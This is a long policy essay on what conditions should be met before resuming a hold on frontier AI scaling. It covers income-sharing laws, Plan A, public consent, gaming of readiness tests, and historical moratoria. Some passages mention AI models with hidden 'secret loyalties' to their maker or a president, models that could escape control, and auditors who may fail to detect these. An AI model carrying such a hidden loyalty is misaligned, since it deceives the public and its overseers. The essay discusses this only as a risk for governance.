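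Current figures do not settle the argument. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US output at around 60 percent for over a century. Employers blamed AI for more than 100,000 American layoffs in the first half of the year, but well over a million Americans are laid off or dismissed in an ordinary month. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* also notes a dispute over whether some employers were using AI as an excuse.

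Anthropic has published scenarios to 2030 in which labour's share barely changes in the modest case and falls from 60 to 45 percent in the extreme one. It attaches no probabilities to them. With a range that wide, insurance makes more sense than a fixed programme, and Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) similarly favour policies that would work in many different scenarios. A law could pay every resident

d = (s₀ − s) · y

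a year, where s₀ is labour's share when the law passes, s is its current share and y is output per person. It would pay nothing if the sceptics were right. If the share fell by 15 points with output at about $90,000 a person, it would pay $13,500.

OpenAI has proposed a national fund, financed partly by AI companies, that would pay citizens directly, and a shift in taxes from payrolls to capital gains (Small, 2026, *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss*). Anthropic suggests three levels of income support that start as unemployment rises, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. Anthropic acknowledges in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that voluntary action by companies is no substitute for government.

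The condition should be that a law on sharing AI income is in force, has a source of money and has made at least one payment. Even then, the payments can shrink. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from oil wealth since 1982, and the fund now holds more than $83 billion. But politicians fight over the amount every year, and the 2025 payment of $1,000 was the lowest ever after inflation, according to *The economy runs on paychecks*. Alaskans can at least respond by voting or going on strike. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* describes the fear that a basic income would be fragile once people's labour was worth little. It discusses giving people control of capital, including the means to switch some of it off, which would be a kind of strike for people without jobs.

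### What Plan A would do

Plan A has measures against all three dangers. The most important one for keeping power shared is that companies publish how they train their models. Daniel Kokotajlo, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, compares this to the list of ingredients on food. If researchers found that a model favoured its maker, anyone could judge from the training process whether the company intended this. He wants the public to have this information as well as the government, because otherwise a president could secretly order companies to make their AIs loyal to him. His fallback is several independent auditors, though the public would have to trust them to be honest and competent.

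Published research also lets dozens of companies reach the frontier, and a shared ceiling on capability keeps the leaders from pulling away again. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, puts the chance that Plan A would produce many roughly equal AIs at about 70 percent. The superpowers' threat to destroy each other's new data centres is meant to stop either from breaking the deal and racing ahead, but it would do nothing to stop a government from using AI against its own citizens.

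In this scenario, a citizens' dividend tied to the production of compute, rather than jobs, keeps income widely shared. Only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. The dividend starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035, after adjusting for falling prices, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Paying every American $25,000 a year today would cost about a quarter of US output. Because the dividend depends on compute, most of it would presumably disappear if the deal collapsed and each side destroyed the other's new chips, at a time when hardly anyone had a wage.

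Kokotajlo does not think these measures would be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. He would like power to be less concentrated than it is today, but claims only that Plan A would concentrate it less than the other plans his group considered. According to Astral Codex Ten, most countries would probably get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but no real vote. Plan A might therefore meet the conditions on developers and income while two governments still made most of the decisions.

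### How to establish public consent

The superintelligence statement asks for strong public buy-in, which officials could look for in polls, votes or citizens' assemblies. A poll is quick, and a random sample of 1,000 people usually gives a result within about three percentage points of what the whole population would say. But people answer the question as they understand it. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz predicts that most people will know Plan A as a handful of ideas, chiefly slowing down, a deal with China, monitoring compute and threatening to destroy it. His list doesn't include the dividend or the dozens of companies at the frontier, so a poll on Plan A might show very little about whether people accept how it shares power.

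A citizens' assembly gives randomly chosen people months to study a question, but their conclusions may still differ from what everyone else thinks. In 2004, 160 residents of British Columbia spent most of a year studying voting systems and recommended a new one. In the referendum that followed, 57.7 percent voted for it, just short of the 60 percent the government required. The province voted again four years after that referendum, and support fell to 39 percent.

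An assembly can show what people would accept once they understood the choice, and a referendum shows whether the rest of the country agrees at the time, but neither shows that the agreement will last. Consent to resume scaling should therefore cover one step, with a threshold the government sets in advance, and people should have another say before the next. A referendum every time would be slow and tiring, so an assembly's public recommendation followed by a vote in the legislature may be more realistic.

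AI could also distort the result of a vote. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would serve people better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful cultural changes, which AI might drive. Kokotajlo proposes banning AI that is extraordinarily good at persuasion. Consent means more if people give it before such systems exist. An American vote also cannot establish that Indians consent, and China does not hold free national elections.

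### More developers or more control

The condition that several developers have comparable systems conflicts with the conditions on misuse. If each of n developers has a yearly chance p of letting a dangerous model escape or fall into the wrong hands, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 2 percent, the combined risk is about 11 percent a year with six developers and 45 percent with 30. For 30 developers to pose the same risk as six, each would have to be about five times as safe.

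Publishing research adds to this danger. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* objects that people could use newly published techniques to make existing open-weight models much more dangerous. Plan A's closed weights would not prevent this, since anyone can already download those models.

Putting everything in one tightly guarded project would reduce these risks, but whoever ran the project would have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Monitoring would probably be less intrusive than people imagine. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that an advanced AI chip costs about $40,000, so rules on such chips would not affect anyone's phone or laptop. This eases concerns about ordinary people's privacy more than concerns about who would control the inspectors.

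The conflict is easier to resolve if governments treat chips and developers separately. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new one. If thirty developers rented space in a few well-guarded sites, with inspectors from rival countries at each, verification would be only somewhat harder than with six. Under Plan A, each country supervises its own companies while the others check, so no single regulator would be in charge. Misuse would still grow with the number of developers, so there should be only as many as are needed to prevent a monopoly. Five or six independent developers in three or four countries would probably do more for safety than dozens.

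### Should a safety decision include politics?

People who agree about engineered viruses often disagree about taxes. If ending a hold depends on sharing income, a party that dislikes the tax needed to do so may turn against the hold, and one that likes the tax may prolong the hold as leverage. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* raises this concern about the plan's limit on robots. Democrats might demand a strict limit to protect jobs and Republicans a loose one to create wealth, so the review suggests leaving robots out of the main deal at first. The problem would be worse between countries. China would not sign a treaty that required each member to share power internally, because the Chinese Communist Party would have to give up its monopoly.

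Supporters of such conditions reply that resuming without them is political too, because it favours the people who own the leading models and the governments that can command them. Both may be hard to dislodge afterwards. Kokotajlo thinks nearly everyone, including most chief executives, has a selfish reason to object, since any one of them is more likely to lose a struggle for total control than to win it.

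Both sides are partly right, because the conditions need different treatment. A secret loyalty is a hidden fault in a model, whatever one thinks about taxes, so the audit for it belongs in the safety decision. Rival governments each have an interest in keeping the other from getting a monopoly, so the number of developers is a suitable subject for a treaty. But each country should decide for itself how much income to share and how, and an international agreement should at most require that some law on sharing it is in force. Each country's legislature should pass that law early, while workers can still put pressure on legislators by refusing to work.

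## Can readiness be measured well enough to decide on?

A readiness condition is useful only if people who disagree about AI can agree on whether a country has met it. Some parts of readiness are easy to count, such as respirators in a warehouse. Others, such as whether a regulator would stand up to a powerful company, may stay uncertain until it is too late to act. Companies that want to resume scaling and campaigners who want the hold to continue will also try to influence the result.

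### What makes a good condition

Finke judges relaxation conditions by four qualities:

- **Accuracy**: the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when people try to manipulate it.
- **Verifiability**: everyone can tell whether the condition has come true, and all the members trust the evidence.
- **Preservation of sovereignty**: member states keep enough control over their own decisions, including a plausible way out.
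- **Precedent**: similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

He puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He bases this order on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and expect it to speed up economic growth substantially. Governments that feared AI more would care less about the last three qualities, just as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted inspections they might otherwise have refused.

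Ranking sovereignty above verifiability is debatable. Finke reasons that if no one can physically stop a great power from breaking the agreement, a government that feels trapped will break it. But rivals must also be able to check whether a condition has been met, or each will claim it has whenever that is convenient.

He then rates seven kinds of condition:

| Kind of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
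|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ending the hold takes everyone's consent) | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a member withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A set period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
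| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

His text and table disagree about the first row. The text rates the precedent for having no condition as low, but medium seems fairer, because his own example, the United Nations Charter, has no termination clause and has lasted since 1945.

The important trade-off is between accuracy and verifiability. Progress in preparedness is the only kind of condition he rates high on accuracy, but he rates it only medium on verifiability. He rates a fixed date low on accuracy and high on verifiability. Everyone can agree that five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether hospitals used those years to secure their computers. Companies confident of the end date could even spend the hold preparing to speed up.

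The "high" for preparedness is also generous. Finke calls how best to determine preparedness an "open problem" and doesn't recommend any of his example conditions. A perfect measure would be very accurate, but governments will have to use an imperfect one.

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a company file a digital fingerprint of each new model version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. An auditor can check its length by counting the days since the filing. But annawang expects the problems of stronger models to take longer to surface, so someone still has to judge how long the wait should be.

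### Four ways to find out, and how to cheat

Governments could measure readiness with a checklist, expert judgement, live exercises or a count of incidents. People on both sides could manipulate all four.

| Method | How people who want to resume could game it | How people who want the hold to continue could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Pass a law or buy equipment without training anyone to use it | Keep adding items, or leave a cheap one undone |
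| Expert judgement | Hire or fund the experts, or ask them a narrow question | Insist on a consensus that one sceptic can block |
| Live exercise | Leak the scenario or choose easy targets | Design an attack nobody could withstand, or perform badly on purpose |
| Absence of incidents | Hide incidents or blame them on the user | Cause an incident or exaggerate a small one |

Checklists are easy to use and repeat, but they often measure paperwork rather than practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on each criterion would score 54 percent. It could reach that score just by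 rewriting its policy, because Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were or whether companies kept them.

Finke would like companies to turn their existing model-release rules into conditions for relaxing an international agreement. The rules are currently much too vague for that, because many of their thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Some companies have also weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

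People can also put pressure on whoever does the scoring. The World Bank used to rank countries by how easy it was to do business in them. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the bank had hired to investigate, reported that senior leaders had pressed staff to change the method to improve China's score. The World Bank (2021) then discontinued the ranking. A score that decided when companies could train stronger AI would matter far more to governments than that ranking did.

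Experts can consider things that a checklist leaves out. Finke imagines a council that estimates the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years, both with the agreement and without it. As worded, his rule ends the agreement if the risk is substantially lower with it, which is backwards. He presumably means that the agreement should end once it no longer lowers the risk much. Even with the rule corrected, governments might reject the council's conclusion because they worry more about unemployment than the council does, or less about rogue AI.

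The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a published list of problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. This would be easier to verify, but the list might omit the danger that turned out to matter. Finke also suggests surveying American and Chinese experts about the risks and the best ways to address them, though he expects mostly contradictory answers for now. A council appointed today would therefore reflect the views of whoever appointed it. Asking candidates for forecasts checkable within months, such as how long hospitals will take to install the next critical fix, and giving more weight to those who do well would help.

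The experts' tools may be out of date too. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them. A hold would give auditors time to catch up.

People can cheat on exercises, though exercises are harder to fake than checklists because they measure what people do. In June 2003, guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee were tested with four mock attacks. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), the test was meant to provide realistic data for the site's security plan, but two guards had seen computer simulations of all four attacks shortly beforehand. POGO's *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 is Nothing New* quotes the inspectors' finding that in earlier years guards had learned which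 building and wall the attackers would choose. Y-12 stores enriched uranium, so organisers of an AI exercise shouldn't expect high stakes to prevent cheating.

An honest exercise can also mislead if the testers do not try hard enough. Finke describes a trial of safeguards against misuse in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers to ten questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When anyone could take part, several people got all ten within five days. Whether safeguards pass therefore depends partly on how many people test them and for how long.

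### Why a quiet year proves little

The simplest condition for relaxing a hold is a set period without a serious AI incident. Organisations already track AI incidents, and Finke cites one database that recorded 370 in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. He rates this condition high on verifiability and medium on accuracy.

Medium is too kind if the aim is to prevent rare disasters. If the chance of a catastrophe is q each year, the chance of n quiet years in a row is

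(1 − q)^n

If the yearly risk of a catastrophe were 45 percent, five years without one would still happen about one time in 20. So at the usual 95 percent confidence level, five years without a catastrophe would rule out only yearly risks above about 45 percent. Smaller incidents are more frequent and so more informative, but they may have different causes from large ones.

During a hold, incidents come from models that people already have. As Finke points out, it is far from clear that a lack of incidents under the restrictions means that development would be safe without those restrictions. A lack of incidents is only a weak reason to relax the hold, though a serious incident is a good reason to delay relaxing it.

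Incident counts can also make a government with good monitoring seem less ready than one with no monitoring, because it will find more incidents. A similar problem arose when researchers compared countries' pandemic preparations with their reported deaths.

### A ranking that met a real pandemic

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019, just before COVID-19. Their researchers used public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What a Global Health Survey Found Months Before the Coronavirus Pandemic*. The United States ranked first with 83.5 points out of 100, and Britain ranked second. The average score was 40.2.

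The American response to COVID-19 soon made that ranking look wrong. GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* (2020) explained in April that the top score did not mean the country was adequately prepared. America ranked 175th for access to health care and scored zero for public confidence in its government, but strong laboratories and other advantages raised its total. According to NTI, South Korea and Thailand had similar capacities and used them far more effectively. A readiness test should therefore set a minimum for each essential part, because a high average can hide a critical weakness.

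Early studies found little or no sign that the index worked. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found that countries with higher index scores tended to have somewhat more reported COVID-19 deaths per million by July 2020. The correlation was 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation did no better, with a correlation of 0.37. The two sets of scores were also closely correlated with each other, at 0.82, so passing both would have been little more reassuring than passing one.

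Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries more carefully, adjusting for age, income and other differences, and still found that preparedness indices were "not meaningfully associated" with infection or fatality rates. Trust mattered more. They estimated that if people everywhere had trusted each other as much as Danes do, the world might have had 40 percent fewer infections, assuming trust was the cause. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role*, reviewed 20 studies, 12 of which looked at mortality. Seven linked higher scores to higher mortality, three to lower mortality, and three found no clear link, with one study counted twice because the relationship changed direction during the pandemic.

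Defenders of the index reply that the early comparisons were unfair. Countries with good laboratories and records count more of their dead, and rich countries have more old people, whom COVID-19 was much more likely to kill. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for both and finds that a 10 percent higher score went with about 10 percent fewer deaths in the first 300 days. The relationship could also change with time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among major European Union countries and Britain, better-prepared countries had higher death rates early on but lower ones by July 2021.

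Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) make the fullest defence of the index in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They compared the scores of 183 countries with their excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. The correlation was 0.11 before they adjusted for age and −0.39 afterwards, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. The link remained when they took income into account.

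However, the link disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which they say depend more heavily on reported deaths. Some of the researchers also worked for NTI, which helped produce the index. The United States still ranked first on the index but had only the 41st-lowest age-adjusted death ratio among 57 high-income countries.

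Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, help explain the mixed results. Across 59 countries, those with higher scores on the index tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately. They conclude that the index may be better at indicating a country's general capacity than at predicting which of several similar countries will cope best.

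This is a serious problem for using an index to decide when to end a capability hold, because that decision would depend mainly on the United States, China and a few other powerful countries, and the index is least useful for telling such countries apart. Researchers learned this only after a pandemic and several years of argument, and nobody could check an AI readiness index that way before deciding whether to resume.

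Preparation may still be useful, but a country can score well on a list of plans and lack the leadership or public trust to carry them out. Ledesma and colleagues found no significant link between a country's score for exercising its response plans and its death rate. An AI readiness test should therefore measure how well people perform in an exercise, not just whether they have held one.

### What a pass is worth

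How much a pass should reassure people depends on how often societies that are not ready also pass. The numbers in the following illustration are invented. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that society is ready. A test passes 90 percent of societies that are ready and 20 percent of those that are not. After a pass, the chance that society really is ready is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66 percent

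So a pass on a fairly good test still has about a one-in-three chance of being wrong. If companies learn to game the test and double the false-pass rate to 40 percent, the chance that a pass is right falls to 49 percent. It also falls to 49 percent if, instead, people who want to keep the hold sabotage half of the true passes.

A failure is more informative than a pass, which is only a moderate reason to go ahead even when it is honest. In the original example, only 5 percent of societies that fail are actually ready, which makes an honest failure a strong reason to wait. Sabotage raises that share to 23 percent, so officials would need to look into why a country had failed.

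Whether 66 percent is good enough depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the chance that society is ready, E is the harm from resuming too early and W is the harm from waiting needlessly, resuming makes sense when

p · W > (1 − p) · E

At 66 percent, resuming is justified only if E is less than about twice W. Someone who fears an irreversible catastrophe would put E far higher and refuse to resume. With gaming, E would have to be slightly smaller than W, and hardly anyone who supported the hold would accept that.

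If society passes two independent tests of the same quality, the chance that it is ready rises to 90 percent, and resuming makes sense even if E is eight times W. But the tests' errors must have different causes. A second checklist based on the same public documents, or a second exercise run by the same agency, would add much less. A checklist and a surprise exercise run by outsiders would be a better pair.

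### Westover's case against judging safety

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project on 30 November 2026, argues against relying on the kind of judgement that Amodei's proposed risk assessments and audits would involve. It objects to a system that would require each company to make a safety case, a structured argument that its model will not cause harm or escape control. If outside auditors found the argument unconvincing, the company would have to halt until it had answered them.

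Part of his complaint is about timing. He compares the system to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks. Thieves could also steal a company's methods before it deployed anything dangerous. And a promise to stop later is hard to believe, so it does little to persuade rivals to slow down.

Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to make confusing and controversial judgements while companies pressed them to approve. He thinks companies would probably carry on dangerously with official approval. He also worries about favouritism and pauses that last too long.

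The timing argument mostly does not apply to readiness conditions, because companies have already stopped during a hold and failing the test just means the hold continues. In his analogy, the car is parked and the question is whether to start driving again. Theft remains a danger, but governments could include the security of the companies' own computers in the test.

The argument about measurement does apply, and in some ways society is harder to measure than a model. An auditor can run the same test on a model many times, but can't repeat a pandemic to see how reliably a country responds. Political pressure would also be at least as strong, because a government would often be judging its own work. Still, some parts of readiness can be measured without new science. Engineers already know how to measure how quickly a software update is installed and how many machines have it.

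Westover also wants to keep a role for judgement. He thinks risk assessment is important and wants it developed into a science. His preferred plan includes limiting the use of AI for AI research immediately, then trying to agree on a worldwide ban that would last until researchers had a science of building powerful AI safely. Someone would have to decide when that science existed, and companies would press them to say it did.

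This points to the best reply to his objection, which is that any rule for resuming involves judgement, and testing gives that judgement some evidence. Even setting a fixed date means guessing in advance how long preparation will take. The danger he describes is greatest when a pass automatically permits the next step. Under a safer rule, failure would block that step, while a pass would only allow governments to consider it. They would then have to publish the results and explain their decision.

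Observers from rival countries could help expose a fake pass, since China would have a strong reason to point out that an American exercise was too easy. But this safeguard would fail if both governments wanted to resume. Westover's warning about pressure would still apply in that case, and independent scientists and journalists would also need access to the results.

### What officials could test today

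Cyber defence is the easiest of the five kinds of readiness to test now, partly because criminals' attacks show whether the tests work. If hospitals that did well in exercises suffered as many successful attacks as other hospitals, officials would find out within a year or two and could change the test. The makers of the health index had to wait for a pandemic to check theirs. But the test results apply only to attackers roughly as strong as today's.

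Officials can separately test parts of a pandemic response, such as DNA screening, respirator stocks and early detection. They cannot test the whole response, because they cannot rehearse months of fear and disagreement in a population that may not trust its government. Bollyky and colleagues found that trust was among the most important differences between countries.

State capacity is also partly testable. Exercises with planted faults and timed withdrawals can show whether officials have the skills, but not whether they would act against a company with allies in the White House when billions of dollars were at stake. Their record in real cases would be better evidence, but there have been very few such cases so far.

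An international agreement would be easy to verify once it existed, because the text would be public and inspectors could report whether they had gained access to the data centres. The United States and China currently have no such agreement. If they reach one, a few years of successful inspections would be encouraging, but anyone judging readiness would still have to forecast whether the agreement would survive a crisis.

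Shared power is the hardest condition to test. Officials can count independent developers and check that a law on sharing income has produced a payment. Auditors can look for secret loyalties in a model, though they may fail to find them. But no exercise can reproduce years in which people slowly lose influence, or show what a president would do with an obedient AI workforce. Governments can require these protections before scaling resumes, but they cannot yet test whether the protections would be enough.

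## How did other moratoria with conditions end?

Governments and scientists have halted other activities until a condition was met, and these cases give some evidence about how a capability hold might end. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett divides technology moratoria into those that were soon lifted and those that later became indefinite legal bans. In the first group he puts the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, and a partial halt to genetic screening that the American drug regulator ordered in 2013. In the second he puts moratoria on human cloning and on editing the genes of future children, and the halt to nuclear tests that began in 1958. He uses this division to argue against an indefinite AI pause, but it can also be tested separately on cases where the conditions for resuming were stated in advance.

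### Two moratoria that ended

By the early 1970s, biologists could join DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. They usually copied it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

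The halt was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better, or until they had adequate ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. Neither condition set a numerical threshold, and people could disagree about what was "adequate". But meeting either one was enough, so scientists could resume without knowing how dangerous the molecules were if they could contain them.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that the hazards were still extremely difficult to evaluate. The participants nevertheless agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should proceed behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. They had realised that biologists could breed bacteria that would barely survive outside a laboratory. They continued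 to defer a few experiments, such as those with toxin genes or highly dangerous pathogens.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines. NIH (1976) released them on 23 June 1976 and made them stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. A vague condition had eventually become one that people could measure. For one safety level, researchers had to use bacteria of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

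The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted seven months for most of the work, or 23 months if it ended when NIH issued its guidelines. NIH relaxed the rules for *E. coli* in 1979, after experiments had caused no harm. The guidelines have lasted 50 years, and NIH did not propose a policy to replace them until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

The second case is a pause on gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, often to learn how it might evolve. On 17 October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. government stopped new funding for some of this work (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause covered projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. In answers published that November, the U.S. Government (2014) said that NIH had initially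 identified 18 projects that might be affected.

The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy on such research after a broad review. Anyone could check whether it had done so, but the condition did not require evidence that laboratories were having fewer accidents.

The government gave the review to a federal advisory board, allowing six months for advice and three for writing the policy. The board took 19 months to give its advice. The White House issued general guidance in January 2017, and the health department published its framework for reviewing projects on 19 December. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause the same day. The pause had lasted 38 months, more than three times as long as planned.

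In May 2025 President Trump ordered a second suspension in the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). It was to last at least until officials had written a new policy, which was due within 120 days but was finished more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. Borderline projects can get money if an independent body concludes that they fall outside the prohibition.

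Even then, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the borderline projects on hold until agencies had issued guidance and set up the review body. NIH gave agencies 120 days for the guidance, which would have made it due in mid-November, although the policy's opening section allows 180. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad prohibition will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

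Both suspensions were to last until there was a new policy, but the first policy let the research resume and the second banned the riskiest part of it. Similarly, if an AI hold lasted until Congress passed a law, that law could either let scaling resume or restrict it further.

### Two that have lasted for decades

In June 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear power plants. Construction could continue on reactors already started, and two of them opened at Diablo Canyon in the 1980s. Under the state's Public Resources Code, a new plant has to wait until the federal government has approved "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste". The state's Energy Commission must find that this has happened and report the finding to the legislature.

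This condition is fairly easy to judge, even though people could disagree about what counts as "demonstrated". The commission found in 1978 that the condition had not been met, and it is clearly still unmet, because the United States has no permanent repository for this waste.

A 1982 law required the federal government to start taking waste from power companies by 1998, and the government spent roughly $15 billion on a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada fought the project, the Obama administration tried to withdraw it, and Congress stopped paying for it in 2011. California could do little about any of this. The nuclear industry challenged the state law, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983 because the state had an economic reason for it, and the moratorium has now lasted 50 years.

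It is hard to say how many plants California would have built without the law. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about 30 years after 1978, even in states that welcomed them, because reactors had become expensive and unpopular. The condition may have lasted partly because few companies had much reason to fight it.

The moratorium on commercial whaling had more determined opponents. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to keep the decision under review using the best scientific advice, and to assess the effect on whale stocks and consider other catch limits by 1990 at the latest.

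Scientists made this condition measurable by developing a procedure that calculates a safe catch from estimates of the whale population and of past catches. They tested it in simulations that included bad data and environmental change. The procedure allows no catch from a stock below 54 percent of its natural size. This rule is more exact than almost any readiness condition for AI.

But the commission did not use the procedure to reopen whaling. In 1993 the head of its Scientific Committee resigned because members would not adopt it. They accepted it the following year but wanted an inspection system in place before using it, and talks on that system collapsed in 2006. By then many members opposed commercial whaling however many whales there were. Changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes, so a little over a quarter of the members could keep the limit at zero.

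The moratorium has been in force for about 40 years. Norway, which had formally objected to it, resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and set its own quotas using a version of the scientists' procedure. Japan left the commission in 2019 and did the same. Iceland, which rejoined the commission in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium, resumed commercial whaling in 2006. The science was ready by the early 1990s, and the countries that most wanted to hunt whales eventually did so outside the agreement.

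### Conditions that changed or served another purpose

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that a child is born with the change and can pass it on. At an international summit in December 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to use this on patients until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Baltimore chaired the organising group and Berg was a member. Both had signed the recombinant DNA letter 41 years earlier.

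Researchers can measure many of the safety risks, for example by counting unintended changes to the DNA. But nobody defined the consensus, and the organisers did not say which society they meant, how broad agreement had to be, or who would announce it. The 2025 superintelligence statement demands public buy-in and leaves the same questions open.

The consensus requirement soon weakened. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials of heritable editing might be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight. It wanted continuing public participation but did not require consensus first. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The organisers of the next major summit, in 2023, still called heritable editing unacceptable "at this time".

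After 11 years the restraint mostly holds, but the 2015 condition may explain little of that. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 countries prohibited the practice, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it. Some of those laws date from the 1990s. Demand is also limited, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one.

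Britain's wait to join the euro was not a moratorium on a technology, but it shows what can happen when a government sets conditions and then marks its own work. On 27 October 1997 the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, said that Britain would join only if the economic case was "clear and unambiguous". He set five tests:

- whether Britain's economy was in step with the eurozone's, so that both could live with the same interest rates;
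- whether there was enough flexibility to deal with problems;
- whether joining would encourage investment in Britain;
- whether it would help the financial services industry;
- whether it would promote growth, stability and jobs.

Economists can measure interest rates and trade, but Britain's tests for joining the euro had no thresholds, so the Treasury had to decide how much convergence was enough. In June 2003 it published an assessment, supported by 18 studies, and concluded that Britain passed only the test on financial services. The tests also gave the Treasury control over a decision that divided the government, and the Treasury was more sceptical of the euro than the prime minister, Tony Blair.

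Ministers never announced that Britain had passed. The government elected in 2010 ruled out joining the euro, and Britain left the European Union in January 2020, after 22 years of waiting. The assessment may well have been right, since many economists think Britain was better off with its own currency in the 2008 financial crisis. But people who wanted to join could reasonably suspect that no evidence would have satisfied the government.

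### Does Barnett's division hold?

The two research moratoria that ended fit Barnett's first group, if 38 months counts as soon. But gain-of-function research now mostly fits his second group, because the 2026 policy contains a standing prohibition. A moratorium that has ended can return in a stricter form when a new government takes office or the public becomes alarmed again.

The cases in the second group do not fit together as neatly. California's bar was a law from the start, and the whaling limits bound every member that did not object, so neither began as a short voluntary pause that later became binding. Several countries had bans on genome editing long before scientists called for restraint. Even the nuclear test halt fits imperfectly, because the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before the treaty that banned most tests. The euro tests belong in neither group, because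 the question was dropped before anyone answered it.

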